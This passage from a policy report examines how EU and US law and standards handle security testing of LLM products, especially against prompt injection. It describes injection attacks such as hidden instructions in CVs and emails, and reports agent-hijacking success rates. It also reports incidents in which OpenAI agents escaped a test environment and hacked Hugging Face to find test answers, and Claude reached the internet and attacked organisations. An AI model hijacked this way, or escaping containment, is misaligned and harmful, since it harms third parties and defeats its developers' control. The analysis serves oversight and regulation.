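The Commission's guidance suggests a more practical reading. The Commission accepts that manufacturers can't remove all risk, but they must reduce what remains to a level that meets the law's requirements. They can't set that level according to how much risk they are willing to take or what the measures cost. Orrick explains that if the available protections aren't enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

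This is close to David C's advice to limit what a model can do while it processes a stranger's text. Under this reading, the supplier of the email assistant couldn't defend an unrestricted sending tool just by showing that customers like it and that the model resists most attacks. The supplier might have to restrict the tool, and an authority could check that restriction directly.

But the Commission hasn't published a decision that applies this reasoning to prompt injection, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission has also left it to later guidance to explain how the Act fits with DORA and the EU's AI Act. Article 15 of the AI Act has its own cybersecurity requirement for high-risk AI systems.

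Member states generally can't add their own security requirements for selling a product in areas the Act already covers, but any buyer, public or private, can set stricter conditions for what it purchases. For example, a company buying an email assistant can require in the contract that it be tested with an adaptive attack.

### How long the laws took, and what they have achieved

The FDA issued its first guidance on security in device applications in 2014, about nine years before section 524B took effect. The Bank of England also began its programme of simulated attacks in 2014. The European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a voluntary framework for such tests, in 2018. DORA made threat-led testing a binding duty almost seven years later, and the European Commission's detailed rules for it copy TIBER-EU's methods.

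With the Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, the law came first, and the Commission's final guidance followed some 19 months after the Act entered into force. By December 2027, manufacturers will have had three years to prepare, but fewer than 17 months with the final guidance. A legislature can therefore act faster than the FDA's history suggests if it is willing to impose a duty before anyone has settled how to test for compliance. No one has yet settled how to test for prompt injection either.

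The Cyber Resilience Act's testing duty doesn't apply yet, so nobody can have measured its effect. DORA has been in force for less than one three-year testing cycle. The Commission must review DORA by 17 January 2028, but the law doesn't list whether the tests work among the review's topics. Section 524B has been in effect longer, but it doesn't require the FDA to measure whether attacks on devices have become rarer. Counting the applications that the FDA turned away would show only that it enforces the rule.

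The reporting duties may produce better evidence. Under DORA, the EU's financial supervisors must publish yearly figures on major incidents, including their number, effects and costs. Insurers lacked such figures when they began to sell cyber cover. However, when the Cyber Resilience Act's new reporting platform opened in September, it didn't record when a manufacturer learned that attackers were exploiting a vulnerability. The 24-hour reporting deadline runs from that moment, so an authority that suspects a late report will have to ask for the company's records.

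The total cost of required testing is hard to estimate. DORA was partly meant to save money, because financial firms that operated in several countries faced inconsistent testing rules and could pay for the same work twice, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex. Mutual recognition of threat-led tests should reduce that duplication. The Cyber Resilience Act will probably burden small manufacturers most. ENISA worked with them in the summer of 2026 and found that more of them knew about the law than could comply with it, cyberresilienceact.eu reported. A small supplier of an email assistant would have to keep its tests up to date for years, and may well settle for the cheapest automated tool.

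## The EU AI Act and its draft cybersecurity standard

The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to test their products' security, but they must work out for themselves that an email assistant needs testing for prompt injection. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has rules specific to AI. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attacks, and Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to attack their own models in tests. An ordinary email assistant can fall outside both articles, because it isn't high-risk and Article 55 covers only the model inside it.

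### Article 15 and high-risk systems

The Act calls a finished AI product an "AI system" and the company that sells it under its own name the "provider". A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, exams or policing. Software that scores job applications is therefore high-risk, including the software in David C's example of the CV with a hidden instruction.

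Paragraph 5, quoted in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires such a system to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The applicant who hides a line in a CV is making such an attempt. The paragraph also lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including training-data tampering and inputs designed to make a model err. The list doesn't name prompt injection, but the general duty is broad enough to cover it.

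The wording fits indirect injection better than direct injection. If a recruiter who has permission to use the software types an instruction to make it reveal another department's candidates, the provider could argue that no third party attacked the software.

Article 15 requires a result, that the system resist attacks, but doesn't say how well. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. This is closer to a result clause than anything in the rules for medical devices, banks or connected products, but the provider chooses the metrics and thresholds. One maker of hiring software might accept one successful injection in 200 attempts and another might accept one in 20, and each would have to show that its threshold suited the product's purpose.

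*Article 15*, a compliance guide from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, advises providers to run and document stress tests and other security tests, but lists "strong and appropriate" protection among the points that need a contextual assessment instead of a yes-or-no check. It puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

### Article 55 and the most powerful models

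Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to carry this risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including by running and documenting adversarial tests. The developer must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack.

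The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The tests are meant to find very large-scale dangers, such as a model that escapes human control. The leak of one user's tax documents is a much smaller harm. A model's developer still has good reason to test for prompt injection, because attackers could hijack thousands of agents that run on the same model. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results from such tests. But Article 55 doesn't require the developer to test the email assistant that another company builds.

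Testing the model alone would also reveal little about the assistant, because a model that resists injection in one setting can fail in another. The company that builds the assistant chooses that setting, usually after the model's developer has finished testing.

### Products that neither article reaches

The table shows how the Act treats some typical LLM products. The last column covers only checks before a product goes on sale, under the AI Act or the product law it relies on.

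| LLM product | High-risk? | Who assesses its resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant or general chatbot | Usually not | Nobody |
| Coding agent | Usually not | Nobody |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Yes | Its provider |
| Software that scores people's creditworthiness | Yes | Its provider |
| Assistant in a patient monitor that can change alarm settings | Probably | Usually an outside body, under medical device law |

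Researchers have found many of the best-known injection flaws, including EchoLeak, in the products in the first two rows. The Act sorts systems by the harm they could do in their intended use, and drafting emails looks harmless. It gives much less weight to what an attacker could do with the permissions of a product sold for a harmless purpose.

Amendments in 2026 narrowed the high-risk category slightly. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a feature that only assists users or adds convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that summarises notes on a patient monitor might therefore avoid the high-risk rules, but one that can silence an alarm probably could not.

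Providers can also exempt a system from the high-risk rules if it has a use listed in Annex III but poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow clerical task. They have to document their conclusion that the system isn't high-risk, and national authorities can ask to see that documentation.

The 2026 regulation partly closes the gap between models and products. Where one company makes both, as OpenAI does with its browser agent, the AI Office now generally supervises both. The same officials can therefore compare the model's test results with the product's behaviour, but this doesn't create a new duty to test the product.

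When the provider of a high-risk system uses another company's model, the two companies must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The maker of the hiring software could use this requirement to obtain the results of prompt injection tests on the model and permission to attack it. The maker of the email assistant has no such right and depends on what the model's developer publishes.

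### Who assesses a high-risk system

Most providers of systems listed in Annex III assess their own compliance. According to the 2026 regulation, outside assessors currently have a role for only one entry on the list, biometric systems such as face recognition. Providers of those systems can also choose to assess themselves if they have followed harmonised standards. The maker of the hiring software would therefore design the injection test, set the pass mark, run the test and sign the declaration of conformity. An authority might not look at the file until years later, if at all.

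For regulated products, the assessment procedure depends on the law for that product. Some of these laws let a manufacturer do its own assessment if it has followed the harmonised standards. The 2026 regulation confirms that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds a high-risk AI system. However, it must also follow harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These manufacturers have a strong reason to want a cybersecurity standard, because without one, or an equivalent specification, they have to pay an outside body to do the assessment.

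### Terms that the Act leaves unclear

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) examines both articles and compares the law's vocabulary with that of machine-learning research. According to a vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the ambiguities it identifies include inconsistent use of "robustness" and "cybersecurity", an unclear boundary between AI systems and AI models, and uncertainty about what "lifecycle" and "consistent" performance mean.

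Article 15 covers errors and faults under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity, and the weakness behind prompt injection may fall under either. Suppose a customer's email ends with an innocent "please send the file to our accountant", and an assistant asked only to summarise the email sends the file. Nobody attacked the assistant, so this looks like a robustness failure. It would be a cybersecurity failure if a criminal had written the same sentence. The provider needs the same defence and test for both cases, but may have to account for them under different paragraphs of the article.

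"Consistent" performance is just as hard to define. An attack success rate can rise sharply when only the attacker improves, as it did for Claude Opus 5. A provider could then say that the model had performed consistently, while a customer would say that its resistance to attack had collapsed.

The Act gives little guidance on measuring cybersecurity. Under Article 15, the Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "other relevant performance metrics", but cybersecurity is not named in that list. An authority would have little doubt that a hidden instruction in a CV is an attack, so the unclear terms probably matter less than the lack of a measure of how often such an attack may succeed.

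### The draft standard prEN 18282

In May 2026, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, issued a draft standard, prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence*), to supply technical detail in support of Article 15(5). According to its title page, the draft is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice.

Unlike the Act, the draft names prompt injection. It defines the direct form as an attack in which someone gives an AI system "crafted input containing instructions" to influence its behaviour "contrary to its intended use". In the indirect form, the attacker embeds the instructions in data that the system later processes, such as documents, web content or retrieved information. A provider that follows the finished standard would struggle to claim that it did not know about the attack.

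The phrase "intended use" in these definitions could cause trouble because the provider describes that use. If it advertises an assistant that "acts on your incoming mail", it might argue that carrying out a stranger's request is part of the intended use. An assessor should therefore ask for a description that says whose instructions the assistant may follow.

The definitions also overlap. Data poisoning usually means corrupting the data a model learns from, but the draft also applies the term to data that a system retrieves while in use. A hostile passage planted in a company's document store could therefore count as both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

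This overlap may affect which protections a provider considers, because clause 10 groups them by threat. For data poisoning and four other threats, it has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. Clause 10.6, "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs)", has no such headings. It is also short, starting on page 35 and ending by page 36, while data poisoning takes up parts of three pages. The clause could still be demanding if it refers to measures elsewhere in the document.

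### What the draft says about testing

Clause 11 covers verification and testing, and its headings match many of the choices that determine an attack success rate. The heading "Life cycle triggers" concerns when to test. For an LLM product, the important question is whether a new model, a rewritten system prompt or an added tool requires another test. The draft's definition of "configuration" includes system prompts and integration settings, which influence a model's behaviour.

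The part on adversarial testing has subclauses on identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and "attacker knowledge assumptions". The last is encouraging, because an attacker who knows a defence's design can do much better against it. Another heading covers "composite and red-team testing". For prompt injection, the value of this testing will depend largely on whether testers must revise their attacks after a failure or can run a fixed list.

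The clause ends with "acceptance criteria", the limits used to decide whether a result is good enough. These share page 39 with the subclauses on red-team testing and on exploiting models or algorithms, and with the start of the documentation rules, which leaves little room for separate numerical limits for each attack and product type. According to its scope, however, the draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a protection achieves its goal.

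A criterion can be objective without being the same for every provider. For example, a standard could require each provider to set its threshold and choose the attacker it will test against before the test starts, which would fit Article 9. This would stop providers from adjusting the threshold to suit their results, though they could still set a lenient one at the start. A single threshold for all providers would be stricter, but it could quickly become outdated as attackers improved.

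According to the draft standard's introduction, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and the measures don't guarantee protection against every possible attack. David C has reached the same view of prompt injection. One successful injection therefore wouldn't by itself prove that a provider had broken the standard.

The introduction also allows a provider to use another measure if a technique isn't reasonably attainable, and to justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while defences are immature, but when providers assess their own products, no outsider has to read the justification before the product is sold.

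The draft standard appears to cover limits on what a system can do, since it defines a "control" as a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack. Blocking outgoing email while the prompt contains a stranger's text fits that definition well. However, the draft leaves the conventional security of the surrounding infrastructure to other standards, so a provider could treat the email tool's permissions as outside the draft's scope. The final text would be more useful if it required testers to check such limits directly.

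The standard could also be useful beyond high-risk systems, since its introduction allows providers of other systems to apply it. A company buying an email assistant could make compliance with the standard a condition of the contract, even though the AI Act doesn't require it for that product.

### From draft to legal force

CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to their national members on 7 May 2026 to comment and vote on. This enquiry closed in the summer. The standards catalogue that carries the draft lists no result and gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

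A positive vote could lead to publication fairly quickly. In October 2025 the two bodies decided that standards for the AI Act could skip the usual final vote if the enquiry succeeded, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes a similar plan for standards in general from early 2027, but only if the committee makes no technical changes after the enquiry. This gives the committee some reason to leave a weak testing clause alone, because improving it could delay publication by months.

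The published standard would create a presumption of compliance only once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission explains that its officials first review whether a published standard accurately reflects the Act, and have it cited if they are satisfied. From then on, an authority that disputes compliance has to prove its case.

Following the standard remains voluntary, so a provider can show compliance in another way. Most will probably prefer the standard, because otherwise they would have to persuade an authority that a test of their own was good enough.

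The presumption makes the quality of the testing clause very important. If the standard accepted a test with a fixed list of old attacks, a provider could pass it and gain legal protection for a product that an adaptive attacker would easily defeat. An authority would then be worse off than with no standard. The Commission's review is the main safeguard against this. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers but don't write the text.

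Article 55 has no equivalent standard, because those under development cover only high-risk systems. Developers of the most powerful models can instead follow a code of practice that the Commission has endorsed. Following the code gives them less legal protection than following a standard would, because the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

### Why the deadlines moved

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, with a later date for AI in regulated products. The standards weren't ready and many national authorities weren't in place, so EU legislators postponed the rules through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July. Article 15 will now apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

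The delay is defensible because, without a standard, thousands of companies would have had to assess themselves against a resilience requirement that nobody had turned into a test. But it also lets makers of hiring software sell it for another 16 months without having to meet Article 15. If CEN and CENELEC publish the cybersecurity standard on schedule, providers will have less than eleven months to apply it, and the Commission's review will take up part of that time.

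The high-risk rules won't apply to a system that is already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling others of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

A maker of hiring software could therefore launch in November 2027 and avoid Article 15 until it redesigned the product. How long the exemption lasted would depend largely on whether a new language model counts as a significant change in design. The maker could argue that the screens, data and purpose were the same as before. An authority could reply that the model makes the decisions and that replacing it can greatly change the product's resistance to attack. The authority has the better argument, and if it prevails, few LLM products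 will keep the exemption for long, because their makers often replace models.

### Compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act

A high-risk system may also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. To avoid duplicate work, the EU lets a provider use compliance with that law to satisfy the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the 2026 regulation copied it into the AI Act to make it easier to find. The AI Act's duties for the uses in Annex III will start on 2 December 2027, and those of the Cyber Resilience Act on 11 December 2027.

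This shortcut works only to the extent that the provider's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers what Article 15 requires. A declaration based only on password rules and software updates shouldn't be enough for a product that reads strangers' CVs. The shortcut doesn't apply to Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

It is also unavailable for products outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Hiring software that customers install could use it, but the same software offered only through a website usually couldn't and would have to meet Article 15 directly. Its maker therefore can't avoid a specific AI security duty by keeping the software on its own servers.

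### The British code and ETSI EN 304 223

Another standard already covers AI security more broadly. In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, with 13 principles. ETSI, one of Europe's three recognised standards bodies, turned it into a technical specification that April and later into a European standard, EN 304 223.

Both documents list indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software, and neither is limited to high-risk uses. They call on developers to test models and systems before release, and to treat a major update as a new version that needs new security tests. They also call on the organisations that run these models and systems to test them again before deployment, and recommend independent testers with relevant skills. For an email assistant, the documents are in some ways more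 suitable than the AI Act because they cover the product as well as the model and address updates.

The British code carries no penalties, and a company that ignores ETSI's EN 304 223 breaks no law. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, and following ETSI's standard doesn't create a presumption that a system satisfies Article 15. Neither document sets a maximum attack success rate, so a supplier could follow every principle and still sell an assistant that often obeys hidden instructions.

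EN 304 223 may have more effect through contracts. A buyer can already cite it for any AI product, while prEN 18282 is still a draft. The buyer would have to specify the details it leaves out, including the attacker, the number of attempts and the acceptable result.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first major cases concern tests that went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both cases raise the question of how far the Act applies to testing before release, though neither was about prompt injection.

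OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In its first requests to leading developers, the Commission asked about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

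Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to the two incidents, because both happened during tests and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said the Act is product legislation built around ideas such as "placing on the market". He said experts haven't agreed how far the office can use its powers before a developer releases a model.

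The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a large training run until they retire the model. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase is meant for planned trials and doesn't easily fit a model that breaks out by accident.

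Article 55 makes more sense under the Commission's reading. Developers do much of their adversarial testing before release, when the model is still easy to change. If the exemption covered everything before release, the AI Office could ask for the results once the model was on sale but would have little influence over how the developer ran the tests. But the lawyers' reading is closer to the wording of the exemption, and a company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover would have good reason to take the question to court.

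The outcome could also affect how companies test for prompt injection. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems. Such limits would make an escape less likely, but an injection test is most informative when the agent has the same tools and connections it will have in real use. Testers would therefore need to build convincing copies of websites and mail servers.

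## United States enforcement, guidance and government purchasing

The United States has no equivalent of Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. No federal law in force, and apparently no state law, requires the maker of an email assistant or coding agent to test it for prompt injection. American suppliers still face some pressure, because officials can sue them over misleading claims or careless security, and federal agencies can put conditions in their contracts.

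### Laws that come close

A few industries have general testing rules that could cover an AI product, such as the FDA's rules for medical devices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has a Safeguards Rule for mortgage brokers, car dealers that arrange loans and other financial firms that aren't banks. The rule generally requires a firm to run a penetration test every year unless it monitors its systems continuously. If a mortgage broker lets an AI assistant read customers' files, the test should include the assistant. But the rule doesn't mention prompt injection, and it applies to the broker, not the assistant's supplier.

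State laws on "frontier" AI apply to the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so the theft of one user's tax documents would not qualify. New York has a similar law, and the Illinois legislature has passed a bill, SB 315, that differs mainly in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

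Texas has a broader AI law that mentions adversarial testing only as a defence. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through such testing. The violations include unlawful discrimination and encouraging self-harm, so the law gives the maker of an email assistant little reason to test for prompt injection.

### How the FTC turned consumer protection into security duties

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices but doesn't mention security. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

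The FTC's first data security cases were about broken promises. In 2003 it accused the clothing company Guess of telling customers that their data was safe while its website was open to SQL injection, by then a well-known attack. Guess settled by accepting a consent order, which binds only the company that signs it. The order required a security programme and an outside assessment every two years. In 2005 the FTC went further, arguing in a case against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club that poor security could be unfair even if the company had promised nothing. In 2015, in a case against the hotel group Wyndham, a federal appeals court accepted that the FTC could use its power over unfair practices this way.

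Another appeals court set a limit in 2018 when it threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a "reasonable" security programme without saying what the company had to do. The FTC has since written more specific orders, which commonly require a penetration test every year. The ruling gave the agency a reason to prefer such requirements, because a court can more easily tell whether a company ran a yearly test than whether its security was reasonable.

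The FTC could use the same approach against the maker of an email assistant. If the company advertised that its product stops prompt injection when one attack in five had succeeded in its own tests, the agency would have a straightforward deception case. An unfairness case would be harder because no supplier can fully prevent prompt injection, whereas Guess could have prevented SQL injection at little cost. The FTC's best argument would probably be that the supplier could have limited the damage cheaply, for instance by having the assistant ask the user before sending any email.

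The threat is also fairly weak for a first offence, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for breaking section 5 unless the company is already under an order.

### The FTC's demands on OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026 the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* and Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises what an unnamed source told Curi. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The source also said the FTC planned to question executives under oath and send demands to other AI organisations.

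The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency wants to compare what the companies promised with what they knew, as it did with Guess. Documents about "safeguards" could easily include the results of prompt injection tests, although the recent incidents that led to the demand weren't prompt injections. The demand isn't an accusation, but a company that kept poor test results private while advertising its product as secure would have reason to worry about such a comparison.

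### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face that July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that about 700 AI agents took part in an intrusion lasting roughly two and a half days. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI says the agents got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

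The agents acted on their own while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. No outsider had planted instructions for them, so this wasn't prompt injection. A test for prompt injection would have shown little about whether the agents would break out of the test environment by themselves.

Bonta relies on two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public-nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with its models. It also alleges that the company ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of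 agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The state wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, but the order is probably the bigger threat to OpenAI.

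OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical report it had published, an independent report it had commissioned and the stronger safeguards it had introduced. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### What the suit implies about testing

The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in an environment that couldn't contain them and didn't monitor them closely enough. It doesn't allege that OpenAI tested too little. If the state wins, the clearest lesson for other developers will be to contain and monitor their tests. For example, a company running injection tests would have to make sure that a hijacked agent couldn't send real mail to strangers.

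Establishing a duty to test products before sale would require a further step. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. Prompt injection is at least as foreseeable, since several governments' cyber security agencies have publicly warned about it. A prosecutor could argue that a company engages in an unfair practice if it sells an assistant with access to people's files without checking what a hostile email can make it do. California's suit doesn't make that argument, and a court might reject it even if OpenAI loses.

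The case could also discourage testing. OpenAI's own count of incidents became evidence against it, and a cautious lawyer might tell a smaller company not to look for problems it would then have to explain. But a supplier that advertises good security without testing it also takes a legal risk, because it has no evidence to support the claim. The safest course is probably to test, fix what can be fixed and describe the remaining risk honestly.

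### Federal guidance on AI security

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published or proposed several documents that are relevant to prompt injection. Its Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general cyber risk framework to AI. The profile covers how organisations should secure their AI systems, use AI for defence and prepare for attackers who use AI.

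The AI control overlays that NIST proposed in August 2025 are closer to a list of things to do. Each overlay adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system, such as a generative AI assistant, a single agent or a group of agents. The catalogue already includes a control for penetration testing, CA-8, so an overlay would be a natural place to specify that a penetration test of an email assistant should include indirect injection. Federal agencies have to use the catalogue for their own systems, but private companies don't.

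NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done the most detailed work on indirect prompt injection against AI agents, which it calls agent hijacking. In January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it reported tests on an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack in the AgentDojo test set succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new attack the institute's testers wrote for this model succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating their attacks up to 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

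The American government therefore had good evidence that fixed attack lists are weak before Nasr and colleagues published their evidence. CAISI has also used hijacking tests to compare models. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on the American models it tested. It had no power to order a supplier to improve. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure AI agents, including against indirect injection.

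### How guidance can become a standard of care

A company can ignore all of these documents without breaking a law, but they could still matter if a customer sued over a leak. In a negligence case, the court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done, and the customer's lawyers can use published guidance as evidence. Neither the guidance nor common industry practice settles the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for lost cargo because the boats had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried radios at the time. By the same logic, a supplier of AI assistants couldn't excuse itself by showing that its competitors don't test either.

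Some states connect guidance to liability more directly. Since 2018, an Ohio law has given companies a defence against certain data-breach claims if their security programmes reasonably follow a recognised framework, such as NIST's. If the final versions of NIST's AI documents called for injection tests, companies wanting such a defence would have a reason to run them.

A customer who sues would still have to prove that the missing test would have prevented the leak, and software contracts usually limit what the supplier has to pay. The supplier could reply that no test finds every attack, but that reply is weaker if the customer can show that an ordinary control, such as an approval step before sending files, would have stopped the leak. Such a lawsuit may therefore do more to encourage limits on an assistant's tools than tests of the model.

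### The government as a buyer

Federal agencies can demand tests by contract, as the card networks do. Cloud services that agencies use generally need authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). On its traditional route, an independent assessor runs a penetration test before authorisation and again every year. The programme's 2022 instructions for testers describe attack paths such as phishing the supplier's staff or crossing from one customer's data to another's, but they don't include prompt injection. A good assessor would still try it on a service with an AI assistant, but the buyer should check that the supplier included the assistant in the part of the system it submitted for authorisation. FedRAMP has been developing a faster route, called 20x, that relies more on automated evidence.

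The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, proposed standard terms for AI suppliers in March 2026. They focused on the government's rights over its data, where the AI came from and how agencies could use it. Meeting these terms would not show how well a product resists attack.

Congress was more specific about defence. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Department of Defense to write a policy on AI security within 180 days. The policy must cover a list of threats, including "adversarial prompt injection". A separate section calls for a security framework for AI that the department buys, which the department is to apply through its contract rules. The act leaves the department to decide which tests to require, and a supplier has to run a test only if its contract requires it.

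The government can enforce contract terms, unlike guidance, through the False Claims Act. Under the Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the government's loss. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security flaws while claiming the systems met security standards. An AI supplier that falsely certified a prompt injection test could face the same kind of claim.

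### The software attestation, a requirement withdrawn

Federal purchasing rules can also loosen quickly. In late 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had used an update from the software company SolarWinds to enter several US agencies. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order on cyber security. In September 2022 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-22-18, which told agencies to use software only if its producer attested to following NIST's secure development practices.

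The final form, published in March 2024, required a senior official of the company to sign statements about how it built its software. One was that the company used automated tools or comparable processes to look for vulnerabilities, continuously and before each release. The form didn't require test results, and agencies usually had no independent evidence that the statements were true.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered a stricter version in which suppliers would submit evidence for the government to check. President Trump cancelled that part in June 2025. In January 2026, his budget office withdrew the 2022 memorandum through memorandum M-26-05, criticising the old policy as burdensome and as putting compliance ahead of real security investment. Agencies can still ask for the form, but each now decides what evidence it needs.

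The criticism is partly fair, because a supplier could sign the form without making its software any safer. But the stricter version would have partly fixed this, and the government abandoned it before anyone could see whether it worked. The common form was also convenient for suppliers, who could sign it once and give it to every agency. If each agency now writes its own questions, a large supplier may have more paperwork, while an agency without security experts may ask for very little.

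Less than four years passed between the first memorandum and its withdrawal, and no step required a vote in Congress. A testing requirement for AI products could disappear as easily if it rested only on an executive order. The FDA's device rules are harder to undo because Congress put the main duties in a statute.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the main AI safety bill before Congress, would legally require some testing, but only by the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The bill defines catastrophe in nearly the same way as California's law, and its duties increase with the size of the developer.

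A developer counts as "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed it. As with a SOC 2 audit, a developer could pass by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

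A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, and report at least every six months. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard requires a result, but the assessor would have to weigh two quantities that nobody can measure precisely.

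The bill deals better than most rules with tests that go out of date. If a change to a model undermined an earlier finding, the assessor would have to report this within seven days. The department could order an extra assessment at any time, and would have to revoke the licence of an assessor whose methods had become obsolete. Fathom, a group that supports independent verification of AI, praises the bill for not fixing one testing method in law. But the bill would protect licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The exception is where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so a careless assessor could lose its licence but would not owe damages.

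### Anthropic's draft

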